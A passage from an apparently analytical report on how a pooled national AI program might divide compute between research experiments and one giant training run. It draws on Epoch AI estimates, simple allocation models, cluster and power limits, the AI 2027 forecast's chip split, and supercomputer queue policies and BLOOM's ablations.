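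Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same algebra for the choice between training a model and running it for customers. If using ten times more compute on one cuts the compute needed for the other by a factor of ten, a developer should spend equally on both. For the best amounts to differ by a factor of ten, the exchange rate must be below 0.1 or above 10. Likewise, a very lopsided split between experiments and the largest training run requires a very high or very low r.

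### Research already done

In the model so far, a program that runs no experiments has an efficiency of zero. A real program inherits a recipe. Let R0 be the value of past research, measured as the experiment compute that would be needed to reproduce it, B the new budget and S the part of B that goes to new experiments. Then

effective compute = (R0 + S)^r × (B − S)

and the same reasoning as before gives

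S = (rB − R0)/(1 + r)

Tadepalli shows that efficiency is a power of cumulative research under the usual equation for research in which ideas get harder to find. The form used here adds the assumption that parallel experiments don't duplicate one another.

Past research lowers the best budget for new experiments. If r is 1 and R0 is 0.4B, the program should use 30% of its budget for experiments instead of 50%. If R0 is as large as B, it should put its whole budget into the final run.

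If the budget jumps 3.5-fold while R0 stays the same, the best experiment share rises from 30% to about 44%, because the old research is now small compared with what the new budget allows. The next section explains the 3.5-fold figure. The table gives compute in units of the old budget.

| Plan | New experiments | Final run | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old budget, best split | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
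| New budget, best split | 1.55 | 1.95 | 3.80 |
| New budget, experiments still at 30% | 1.05 | 2.45 | 3.55 |
| New budget, all the extra compute in the final run | 0.30 | 3.20 | 2.24 |
| New budget, no new experiments | 0 | 3.50 | 1.40 |

Keeping the old percentages would yield only 7% less effective compute than the maximum possible. Putting all the extra compute into the final run would yield 41% less, even though researchers would have as many chips for experiments as before. If the program stopped all experiments, its model would still have 2.9 times the effective compute of the old one. Officials could easily call that a success, since they would have no model to compare it with that showed the same chips could have reached 3.80 times.

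R0 would also rise if the companies in the pool had each made different discoveries and kept them secret, because the pool would combine those discoveries. If R0 also rose 3.5-fold, the best share would remain at 30%. How much the best share rises therefore depends on how much the companies had been duplicating each other's research.

### Discoveries that last

The model also has to allow for recipes that serve more than one run. Suppose n runs benefit from this year's experiments, and the program values the same percentage gain in each of them equally. This year's budget pays for only one of the runs. Leaving R0 aside, the program should maximise s^(nr) × (1 − s), so the best share is

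s = nr/(1 + nr)

With r = 1, the best share is 50% if one run benefits, 75% if three do, and 90% if nine do.

Epoch AI estimates that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. In the one-run model, that share is best only if r is 9, which would mean that doubling experiments makes training 512 times more efficient, an implausibly large gain. If nine runs benefit from the experiments, 90% is the best share when r is 1.

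The nine-run explanation overstates the value of experiments because it counts the later runs that this year's research will help but ignores the earlier research that helps this year's run. If discoveries last, both must count. Suppose a developer's experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year, in line with the stock of AI chips, and it trains one flagship model a year. This year's experiments then make up 70% of all the research behind this year's model, 21% of the research behind next year's, 6% of the research behind the one after that, and so on, and these percentages add up to 100% at any steady growth rate. Across all the models they help, a year's experiments therefore count as much as all the research behind one run, and the best share returns to r/(1 + r). If the developer cares less about later models than about the next one, the best share is lower still.

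So durability alone can't explain a 90% share at a steadily growing developer. It justifies a bigger share when the program starts with little useful research for its size, which can happen after a sudden jump in compute or when a new training method makes old results obsolete.

The best split can change from year to year, depending on how much the program values each model. Take a program that inherits nothing, has the same budget in each of two years, trains one model a year and values both models equally. With r = 1, its best plan is to spend 64% of the first year's compute on experiments but only 18% of the second year's. If it cares only about the second model, it should spend the whole first year on experiments and the whole second year on a training run that uses what it learned.

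### Other explanations for a 90% share

If r were 1 and OpenAI's 90:10 split were what it seems to be, the company could have doubled the compute for its final runs by cutting its experiment compute by a ninth, which would have raised effective compute by 78%. OpenAI is unlikely to have overlooked this, so probably either the experiments had a benefit that the simple model leaves out, or some of them weren't experiments in the model's sense.

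Some of the compute went to research that does little for the main model's efficiency, such as work on new products, and some went to large models that the company never released. In a hypothetical breakdown of 100 units of R&D compute, 10 go to released models and 90 are counted as experiments. If 20 of those 90 went to product research and 30 to unreleased full-scale models, then 40 units of true experiments supported 40 units of large runs, which is the best split at r = 1.

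The idle chips and failed jobs that Denain and Wu mention are a weaker explanation for the 90% than they seem. If experiments waste half their chip time whatever the split, they are half as efficient at every split, and the best share of spending doesn't change. Waste can therefore explain the 90% only if the company spent too much on experiments.

Spillovers to competitors can't explain it either, because they give a company a reason to run fewer experiments. When rivals copy a discovery, the company that made it loses part of its advantage. A consolidated program would keep the gains that its members used to lose to each other, so in this respect it might be right to use a larger share of its compute for experiments than they did.

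The allocation model may also overstate the value of a larger final run. A bigger AI model costs more to run for every customer, so a company may prefer a small one with an excellent training recipe. If the value of the final run grows only as its size to the power of 0.25, the best ratio of experiments to final run is r:0.25, which gives experiments 80% of the compute at r = 1. A state program with few users would have less reason to keep its model small.

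The explanation with the most serious consequences for a giant run concerns the size of experiments. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, what counts is the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to s/(1 − s). If efficiency grows as that number to the power r, then

effective compute = (s/(1 − s))^r × (1 − s) = s^r × (1 − s)^(1 − r)

For any r below 1, the best share is now r. At r = 0.5 it is 50% instead of 33%, and at r = 0.9 it is 90%. OpenAI's split no longer requires an implausibly high return. The best share is higher because a bigger final run now increases the compute needed for every useful experiment.

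When r is 1 or more, the best final run in this version is as small as possible. The formula must fail at that extreme, because a program that followed it would eventually have an excellent training recipe and no model. The r in this version is also very hard to measure. A developer that keeps its split steady runs the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so growth rates can't be used to estimate the effect of running more.

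### What published returns imply

Economists have estimated a quantity close to r that they call the return to research. It is the percentage by which efficiency rises when cumulative research input rises by 1%. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He compares this with earlier estimates, including Davidson and Houlden's for computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' for computer chess, and one for language models from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 by assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year.

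| Estimate | Return to research | Best experiment share if this were r |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 52% (31 to 72%) |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 65% (52 to 76%) |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 55% (29 to 78%) |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | 45% (35 to 53%) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | about 1 | 50% |

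Taken at face value, these estimates imply that 10% of compute is far too little for experiments and 90% is too much, but none of them measures exactly r.

Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency, 0.92 log points a year (a factor of 2.5), by the growth of research staff, 0.86 (a factor of 2.4). His main evidence for efficiency is the fall in compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. He combines this with three estimates based on training. A discovery that reduces the compute needed to run a model may not make training more efficient. He also measures research input by staff, and moving chips from the final run to experiments doesn't add researchers.

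In the model, r is the return to experiment compute alone, with staff held fixed. In Ho and Whitfill's figures, research compute grew by 1.3 log points a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. If compute has a weight of two-thirds in research effort, effort grew by about 1.15 log points a year, and the return to effort is 1.1/1.15, or about 0.95. The return to experiment compute is two-thirds of that, so r is roughly 0.64 and the best experiment share is roughly 39%. With the weight of 0.20 that Douglas and Verstyuk give to compute, the same return to effort would imply a share of only 16%.

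Whitfill and colleagues give the same return of 0.95 but assign the two-thirds to labour. This looks like a mistake, because Ho and Whitfill's growth rates produce 0.95 only if the two-thirds belongs to compute.

Crediting experiment compute with all efficiency growth gives a rough ceiling on r and on the experiments' share of compute. If experiment compute grew 3.3-fold a year, efficiency growth of 1.57-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's small models, implies an r of 0.38 and an experiment share of 27%. Threefold efficiency growth implies a share of 48%, and Epoch AI's guess of tenfold growth implies 66%. If part of the measured gain came from applying old ideas in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, r is lower and the final run should get a larger share.

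*How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes* quotes an interview in which a researcher on Google's Gemini program guessed that ten times the compute would make the program perhaps five times faster. That is an elasticity of 0.7 for the pace of research. Dividing it by β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, gives r. If β is 1, r is also 0.7 and the best share is 41%. In the same interview, he described choosing between the research program and "scaling the last best thing that you landed on" as a strategic decision for every pre-training team.

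One shortcut is to estimate r from company spending, using the rule that each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues add that this rule requires research effort to have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles research effort. If a company doesn't optimise perfectly, its budget shares still reflect what it believes about its inputs.

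However, the inputs in this rule are researchers, experiments and the inference compute that runs AI agents. The rule excludes the final run because that run uses the results of research instead of producing them. A compute share of two-thirds measures how much experiments contribute to research compared with salaries, not how research compares with a larger run. Extending the rule to the whole R&D budget would turn OpenAI's 90:10 split into an r of 9, with the problems described above. It would also be circular, because the program would be using companies' splits to work out what the split should be.

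Whitfill and Wu separate two decisions. A developer first chooses how much to spend over time on training, serving customers and research effort, and then finds the cheapest mix of compute and labour for that research effort. They estimated only the second decision. No one has yet directly estimated the first, which is the one a consolidated program would face.

### Order, uncertainty and stopping

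The model multiplies efficiency by the size of the run, which assumes that a better training recipe helps runs of every size equally. Cunningham and colleagues call this assumption misspecified, since many gains grow with scale. They also consider an extreme alternative in which efficiency counts only up to the level of training compute. Research beyond that level would be useless until the run grew, so a program would have to increase efficiency and training compute together.

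The model also leaves out time. GPU-hours can't be saved for later, so a program that finishes its experiments in June has to find another use for those chips in July. Waiting also has benefits that don't come from the program's own experiments. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* argues that very long runs lose out to runs that start later, because the later ones use better hardware and algorithms. This limits how much compute a program can usefully put into one run by stretching it over more months. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation, does include time. A planner decides in each period how much effective compute goes to training, and this determines how fast the largest run grows. But the planner's alternative to training is running finished models.

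Experiments also have a minimum useful size. Suppose a trial gives reliable results only if it uses at least a tenth as much compute as the final run. With a 10:90 split between experiments and the final run, one trial uses 9% of total compute, which is nearly the whole experiment budget, so the team can't compare even two recipes at that size. With an even split, it can run ten trials. The model's smooth curve ignores this minimum, so it overstates the value of very small experiment budgets.

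The program wouldn't know r, the return to experiments. Across Tadepalli's interval for r, from 0.45 to 2.52, an even split in the one-run model gives at least 71% of the best possible effective compute. Putting 10% into experiments and 90% into the final run gives 78% of the best at the bottom of the interval and 2% at the top. A program that is unsure of r should therefore stay near an even split, and it needs good evidence that r is low before it plans to put nearly everything into the final run.

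The program can collect some of that evidence as it goes. Suppose r is either 0.5 or 2, and the program can't yet tell which. The best experiment share is a third in the first case and two-thirds in the second. The program can start by spending a third of its budget on experiments. If the results are disappointing, it puts the rest into the final run. If they are good, it keeps experimenting until it has spent two-thirds. Either way, it ends up with the best split. A program that starts with the giant run can't do this, because it will have already used the compute by the time it learns that experiments were worth more.

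The plan works only if a third of the budget is enough to tell the two cases apart, which is doubtful when the most informative experiments are also the largest. The program must also be free to delay or shrink its final run midyear, which would be hard if it had already promised a launch date.

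## What pooling would change: one giant run, more experiments, or larger ones

The last premise of the worry is that a giant run takes chips that experiments need. Whether this is true depends on how much chip time the run uses, when it happens, and which clusters it occupies.

### Berg and Ho's giant run

Berg and Ho based their figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on two calculations. The first assumes Apollo-scale spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going to costs other than hardware, and computing speed per dollar improving by 30% a year. Running all the resulting chips for 100 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit, gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The second extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American buyers to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which gives about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP over the same 100 days. The largest model they knew of,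 xAI's Grok 3, had taken about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Both calculations assume that one run uses nearly all the chips. The 27 million chips are also most of the AI chips in the country, and many of them aren't used for frontier research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other cloud customers' work.

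In a footnote, Berg and Ho consider a milder case in which the project keeps the ratio between its total compute and its largest run unchanged. Pooling alone would then make that run 4 to 5 times larger, which is about a year's normal growth. Their full projection is two years ahead of the trend, or about 16-fold at fourfold growth a year, which leaves a factor of 3 or 4 to explain. They find that Apollo-scale spending is roughly what Nvidia's sales trend already implied, so most of the extra factor probably comes from giving the run a much larger share of the chips, which people worry would leave too few for experiments.

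### Pooling five developers

Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute that five developers used in December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. These estimates total 6.13 million, or 3.5 times OpenAI's.

Suppose a program takes over all these chips and the stock stays the same for a year. Suppose also that each developer had been using half of its chip time for R&D, and a tenth of that half for one final training run a year. The half matches OpenAI in 2025, when about 900,000 of its H100-equivalents went to R&D, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The tenth is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 and may not fit the other four developers.

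An H100-year is one H100-equivalent used for a year. OpenAI's usual final run takes 87,000 H100-years, or about 760 million GPU-hours. That is four times the central estimate for GPT-4.5, a plausible increase for a company whose compute quadrupled in 2025. The five developers together use 0.31 million H100-years for final runs and 2.76 million for experiments.

| Plan | Largest run (million H100-years) | Size relative to OpenAI's usual run | Experiments (million H100-years) | Experiment compute per unit of final-run compute |
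|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate developers | 0.087 | 1 | 2.76 | 9 |
| Pool, same ratio | 0.31 | 3.5 | 2.76 | 9 |
| Pool, same run size | 0.087 | 1 | 2.98 | 34 |
| Pool, one 100-day run on every chip | 1.68 | 19 | 2.22 | 1.3 |

The program can keep the ratio without cutting back on experiments. It trains one model with the compute previously used for five final runs, and has 3.5 times as much experiment compute as OpenAI had. It could run as many experiments as OpenAI did and make each one 3.5 times larger, so that the experiments grow with the final run.

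If the pooled program kept its largest run at OpenAI's usual size, it would have only 8% more experiment compute than the five developers combined, because their final runs used so little compute. The bigger change is that one team would control all of it. In a year, that team could train 34 complete models of flagship size and compare recipes at full scale instead of extrapolating from smaller models, or it could train about 1,100 models the size of GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimates that one existing site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta, could complete 23 runs of that size a month.

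The plan with one 100-day run works out as follows.

1. The run takes 100 of 365 days, which is 27% of the year's compute: 6.13 million × 100/365 = 1.68 million H100-years.
2. This is 19 times OpenAI's usual 87,000.
3. On the other 265 days, half of the chips serve customers and the other half run experiments: 6.13 million × 265/365 × ½ = 2.22 million H100-years.
4. The five separate developers had 2.76 million for experiments, so the total falls by 19%.
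5. Dividing 2.22 by 1.68 gives 1.3 units of experiment compute for each unit in the final run, down from 9.

At 25% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the run comes to 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and on Berg and Ho's assumptions to 4.2 × 10²⁸.

Experiments lose so little because half of the run's chip time is taken from serving customers. Another 18% comes from the final runs that the five developers no longer do, and only 32% comes from experiments. Even after the cut, the program's researchers have 2.8 times as much experiment compute as OpenAI's did.

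The fall from 9 to 1.3 is more serious. Suppose a team wants to test recipes at a tenth of the size of its final run. OpenAI's experiment budget would be enough for 90 such trials, but the program's larger budget would be enough for only 13, because each trial would be almost twice the size of OpenAI's usual flagship run. If Whitfill and Wu are right that the number of near-frontier experiments drives research, the program has lost 85% of this input while its total experiment compute has hardly changed.

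The one-run model from the previous section gives a rough estimate of this. With a return to experiments of 1, the giant run yields 4.4 times the effective compute of the same-ratio plan, or 2.2 times if the program keeps serving customers and trains a smaller model. If only near-frontier experiments count, the advantage shrinks as the return rises and disappears at a return of about 0.9. The giant run is therefore the better plan for the next model over most of the plausible range of returns. But the one-run model leaves out how the giant run would set back later generations of models, and it assumes that the program can use any chip for any purpose at any time.

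### Run length and customers

OpenAI alone has around a billion users, so a program that stopped serving customers for 100 days would cut off a large part of the public, along with the companies that build products on these models. Epoch AI notes that the developers may be unable to move some of the chips that serve customers to research, because cloud companies use them to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers.

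The next table varies the length of the run and compares stopping service with continuing it. Experiments stop during the run in every row.

| Run length | Customers during the run | Size relative to OpenAI's usual run | Change in annual experiment compute | Experiment compute per unit of final-run compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | Cut off | 9.6 | −4% | 3.2 |
| 50 days | Served | 4.8 | −4% | 6.3 |
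| 100 days | Cut off | 19 | −19% | 1.3 |
| 100 days | Served | 9.6 | −19% | 2.7 |
| 200 days | Cut off | 39 | −50% | 0.4 |
| 200 days | Served | 19 | −50% | 0.8 |

The loss to experiments depends only on how long the run lasts, while cutting off customers doubles the size of a run of the same length. If the program kept serving customers, a 19-fold run would take 200 days and halve the program's experiments. A run of about 36 days would take nothing from experiments, because it would use only the chip time that final runs took before. With customers served, this is the same-ratio plan.

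Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that training runs are getting 1.4 times longer each year, and projects that frontier runs will last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval: 2026 to 2036). At that rate, if 100 days is normal now, about 200 days would be normal in two years. A program that followed this trend and used all its chips for the run would reach the bottom rows of the table, where the worry is justified even when compute is measured in plain GPU-hours.

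The example also assumes a constant stock of chips, but every developer's stock has changed over time. If the pool quadrupled over the year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, a run in the first 100 days would take 15% of the year's compute and a run in the last 100 days would take 42%. Experiment compute would be 6% lower in the first case and 36% lower in the second, so the people running experiments would have a strong reason to want the run finished early. But the later run would be 2.7 times larger, which would give the program a strong reason to wait.

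Other uncertainties matter less. The 19% loss doesn't depend on the size of anyone's fleet, so it isn't affected by the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind, which has a 90% range of 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If final runs took a fifth of R&D compute before pooling instead of a tenth, however, the loss would be 9% and the giant run would be about 10 times the usual size.

### The best-connected clusters

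The analysis so far has assumed that all chips are interchangeable. In training, however, chips must exchange results at every step, so a large run needs fast links between them. Small ablations can run on a single server anywhere, but near-frontier experiments and derisking runs need the same large, well-connected clusters as the final run, and few such clusters exist.

At the end of 2025, the largest campus built for Anthropic, in Indiana, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of the pool. The run in the example would need 13 campuses of that size. A trial at a tenth of the run's size would occupy the Indiana campus for 130 days. A program could therefore leave thousands of scattered servers free for research and still have no site large enough for the experiments that most resemble its final run.

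Developers already spread some runs over several sites. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were trained across multiple clusters. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* describes Google's method, in which each tightly linked group of chips trains a complete copy of the model on different text, then combines its updates with those of the other groups. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites. Microsoft says its network between data centres can carry up to 400 terabits, and one of its executives thinks training across regions may become the only feasible way to do the largest runs.

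The pooled run would go well beyond anything these companies have described. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that when more chips share a run of fixed duration, they have to move more data every second, both inside each chip and between chips, which limits how many can usefully take part. The analysis covers runs beyond 10²⁸ FLOP, which would include the pooled run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. But that plan relies on new data centres built next to selected power plants, while a program that seized existing sites could not choose their locations.

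The program would also have to make different chips work together. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips. About half of Anthropic's fleet, measured by power, was Amazon's Trainium2 at the end of 2025. Google's own TPUs make up three-quarters of the computing capacity it owns, and AMD chips provide a fifth of Meta's. If every step of a run had to wait for the slowest chip, the faster chips would sit idle much of the time. The program might do better to train on one type of chip and leave the others for experiments. Experiments would then keep far more compute than the simple calculation allows, and the giant run would be much smaller than 19 times the usual size.

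Pooling can help where chips are too scattered to be useful. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* argues that distributed training would let Europe combine clusters that are too small on their own for frontier work. It also notes that this adds no chips, so Europe would still have far fewer than it needs. The same limit applies to an American program that joins sites for one run, because the chips it connects are the ones its researchers were already using.

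Larger sites would ease the conflict between experiments and the largest training run. The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that Meta's Hyperion and Microsoft's Fairwater will each have about 5 million H100-equivalents when complete. One such site could complete the 1.68 million H100-year run in about four months while every other cluster continued with experiments.

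Power may limit how quickly that happens. Berg and Ho estimated that their 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts and thought the country could supply it. In November 2026, the largest site drew about 1 gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. The 7.4-gigawatt estimate also looks too low, because it seems to assume that a chip running at 40% of its peak speed draws only 40% of its peak power. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to need about 10 gigawatts for 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. At that rate, 27 million would need 14 to 18 gigawatts.

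### Experiments have to come first

An experiment can improve a training run only if it finishes before the run starts. If the program trains from January to early April, it has to use last year's recipe. The 2.22 million H100-years of experiments that follow can help with post-training and the next model, but not with this model's pre-training. If the run starts in late September instead, the same experiments can all contribute to it, even though the annual compute total is the same.

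Larger jumps need more preparation. Berg and Ho give this as a reason to doubt their own projection that training compute will grow about a thousandfold by the end of 2027. If a team never scaled up by more than a factor of ten at a time, it would need three successive runs, with derisking in between, to reach 500 times the compute of Grok 3. The whole pool could finish a trial with a tenth of the 100-day run's compute in ten days. But if the trial revealed a problem, the team might need weeks to find the cause, and more chips would do little to speed that up.

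Stopping all experiments for 100 days also delays the next generation. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and progress stops during the run, the following model starts with a training recipe 26% less efficient than it would have been. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, as Epoch AI guesses, the loss is 47%. These are upper limits, because researchers can analyse old results and write code while they wait. But they could not test anything until the run ended, and AI research agents would have no chips to run on. The best researchers might well leave for a laboratory abroad where they could keep working.

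Stopping all experiments would also be bad for the main run. When the loss jumps or a model starts to behave strangely halfway through training, engineers reproduce the problem in a smaller run and try fixes there. They also test saved copies of the model as training proceeds. If the main run used every chip, they would have to interrupt it to do any of this.

The program can avoid most of these problems by taking slightly longer. If it puts 80% of the pool into the run, the run takes 125 days instead of 100, and the other 20% gives researchers 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 40% of the R&D chips they normally have. Annual experiment compute falls by 12% instead of 19%, but customers go without service for 25 more days. For a program that has already decided on a giant run, this seems clearly better than stopping research.

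### The case for one giant run

People who favour a giant run can fairly argue that it would measure how a large model behaves, which experiments can forecast but not observe. Training a model with 19 times the usual compute would show whether loss keeps falling along the predicted curves and whether the lower loss brings abilities people care about. The program would learn this about two years earlier than on the normal trend, in which compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

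The giant run would be only one observation, though. If the model did worse than expected, the program couldn't tell whether scaling had stopped working or the training recipe was poor. With the same chip time, the program could train 19 models of the usual size, or one model half the size of the giant one and several smaller ones. The half-size run would give most of the same information about scale and leave compute for finding out what went wrong.

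A giant model can also improve later, smaller models through synthetic data and distillation. Dean illustrates the quantities with a guess about how OpenAI made data for its early reasoning models. In his example, OpenAI's largest model, Orion, produces 5 trillion tokens good enough to use directly. The smaller GPT-4o produces 500 trillion, but OpenAI keeps only about one in sixteen after searching and grading, which leaves some 30 trillion. A better model would need less filtering, and every team in the program could reuse its output. Part of the giant run's compute would then make future training more efficient, as experiment compute does.

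This argument holds only if the program has enough chips to run the giant model. A model with ten times the parameters takes about ten times the compute per token, and the program would need the chips just when its researchers wanted them back. No one has published a measurement of how much better a small model becomes when its teacher gets 19 times the training compute.

Pooling could also make experiments go further by ending duplication among the five developers, including their separate derisking runs. Suppose a fraction d of their experiment compute goes to duplicates. The program's 2.22 million H100-years, with no duplicates, would match the five developers' useful research if (1 − d) × 2.76 = 2.22, which makes d about 20%. If the duplicated share is higher than that, the program could make its giant run and still learn more than the five did separately. That much overlap is plausible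 because the companies build very similar models, but nobody can measure it because of the same secrecy that causes the duplication.

Some duplication is useful, because if one company tests an idea badly and drops it, another may test it well. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks when building artificial general intelligence could become a matter of money and effort, argues that a crash program can use large resources best when it can try several approaches at once and get results quickly. By that standard, experiments are a much better use of the pooled compute than a giant run, which commits every chip to one approach and takes more than three months to give a full answer.

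A merged organisation also might not work as well as the companies it replaced. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs the speed gained by combining compute against more bureaucracy and less innovation, and doesn't reach a firm view on which is larger. It adds that China might respond by centralising its own development. If bureaucracy made the program's researchers a fifth less productive, the program would lose about as much research as it would by doing the giant run.

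### The split in the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. Dean's forecast supplies its assumptions about chips, including how the leading company divides them. The scenario concerns one company rather than a state program, but that company has an average of 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 15 million by late 2027, so its choices resemble those of a pooled program.

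| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The company makes its big run first, training a model with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP from April 2026 to March 2027 on a little over a third of its chips. In chip time, this run is slightly larger than the 100-day run in the worked example, but the company spreads it over a year on part of its fleet, so research never has to stop. The company then does no more large pre-training runs in 2027. Nearly all its training compute goes into post-training this large model, which also helps to produce smaller ones. By the end of the year, its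 most capable model has a fifth as many parameters as the one at the start.

Research experiments grow from 6% of compute to 35%. Dean argues that AI agents make research labour abundant, so experiments become the bottleneck. He keeps the agents' own share at 6% because additional agents would have too few chips to test their ideas. This split depends on the assumption that labour can't easily replace experiments. If it could, the company should run more agents instead.

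Dean's starting point is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates. If synthetic data counts as experiment compute, his 2024 figures give experiments 0.6 units of compute for every unit of training, while Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is 9. Part of the difference is in the definitions, because Dean's training runs can include models that OpenAI never released. But he also justifies training's 40% share by citing four months of pre-training and two and a half months of reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s, which would use only about 22% of the year's capacity on the 250,000 chips he assumes. He also expected customers to take 30% of the compute in 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates about half for OpenAI.

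Dean calls the allocation a best guess rather than an informed forecast, and the later columns depend on AI automating research as fast as the scenario supposes, so the direction of the change is more useful than the percentages. Although the scenario describes a race to build the most powerful AI possible, the leading company gives a shrinking share of its chips to training runs once it has one very large model, and uses most of the freed chips for experiments.

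## How public programs have divided shared machines

No government has yet had to divide a pool of frontier AI chips, but public supercomputing centres have for decades divided their machines between a few very large jobs and many small ones. Some have recently hosted the training of large language models, and the teams published what they tested and how much machine time they used. The teams' budgets were tiny compared with OpenAI's, but their accounts are more detailed than anything a frontier developer has released.

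### Large jobs and small jobs

Supercomputing centres distinguish between capability and capacity computing. In capability computing, a few jobs each fill most of the machine because their problems are too large to solve any other way. In capacity computing, the machine runs many smaller jobs side by side. Final training runs and near-frontier experiments are capability jobs. The billion-parameter ablations in the introduction are capacity jobs.

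The US Department of Energy's leadership computing facilities at Oak Ridge and Argonne favour capability jobs. Congress authorised the facilities in 2004 to provide machines for problems that ordinary computers can't handle. Researchers with smaller jobs can apply to other centres, such as the department's site at Berkeley.

Oak Ridge builds this preference into the queue for its Frontier supercomputer. Under its 2025 policy, a job that needed at least 60% of the machine's roughly 9,400 nodes joined the queue as if it had already waited eight days. A job that needed between 20% and 60% got a four-day head start. A job on 91 nodes or fewer got no head start and had to stop after two hours.

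The time limit would inconvenience an AI team but not stop it. A Frontier node has about one and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so one of the introduction's ablations, at 135 GPU-hours, would take roughly 87 node-hours. On a single node, the researcher would have to save and restart the job more than 40 times. Spread over 44 nodes, it could finish in one two-hour slot, though with some loss of efficiency. She could also bundle dozens of ablations into one job large enough to get the head start.

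Short jobs also help the centre use nodes that would otherwise sit idle. Before a job that needs most of the machine can start, the scheduler has to keep nodes free as earlier jobs finish, and two-hour jobs can run on those nodes in the meantime. Large runs and small experiments therefore compete less than you would expect from their shares of node-hours.

In a consolidated program, these rules would protect large experiments from small ones but not from the final training run, because a queue that ranks jobs by size favours a derisking run and a final run equally. Frontier's policy limited this problem by requiring even the largest jobs to stop after 12 hours and queue again. No project could hold the machine for months without special permission, which a giant training run would need.

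### BLOOM's million GPU-hours

The AI company Hugging Face and language researchers in France started BigScience, an open collaboration to train a large multilingual model and give it away. It ran from May 2021 to May 2022, and more than 1,200 people registered. GENCI, the French agency that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, granted the project time on the machine. The resulting model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters.

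BigScience's architecture group had to decide what model to train. It had exclusive use of 52 nodes, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, for 18 weeks (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*). It kept four nodes as spares, which left 384 chips for 3,024 hours, or 1.16 million GPU-hours. This budget was for the final run alone, and most of the experiments ran on Jean Zay's older V100 chips.

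The group first tested parts of the recipe on models with 1.3 billion parameters. It trained most of them on 112 billion tokens, but used 300 billion to test an extra normalisation layer. Each 112-billion-token run took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/450 of what the group planned for the final run. The group chose 1.3 billion parameters as a compromise between the compute needed and the likelihood that the results would carry over to a model with more than 100 billion. Smaller models would also have scored too close to random guessing on the tests.

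The table gives average accuracy on 27 tasks, where random guessing scores 33.3%. The comparisons used different training text, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| What the group varied | Results | What BLOOM used |
|---|---|---|
| Method of representing word order | ALiBi 43.7%, learned 41.7%, rotary 41.5%, none 41.2% | ALiBi |
| Activation function (a step inside each layer) | SwiGLU 43.0%, GELU 42.8% | GELU |
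| Extra normalisation layer after the input | Without 43.5%, with 42.2% | With |
| Languages in the training text | English only 41.7%, 13 languages 38.6% | 46 languages |
| Source of English text | The Pile 42.8%, C4 42.8%, OSCAR 41.7% | A new collection, ROOTS |

The experiments clearly changed the recipe in the first row. BigScience started from GPT-3, which did not use ALiBi, a recent method that beat every alternative by two points.

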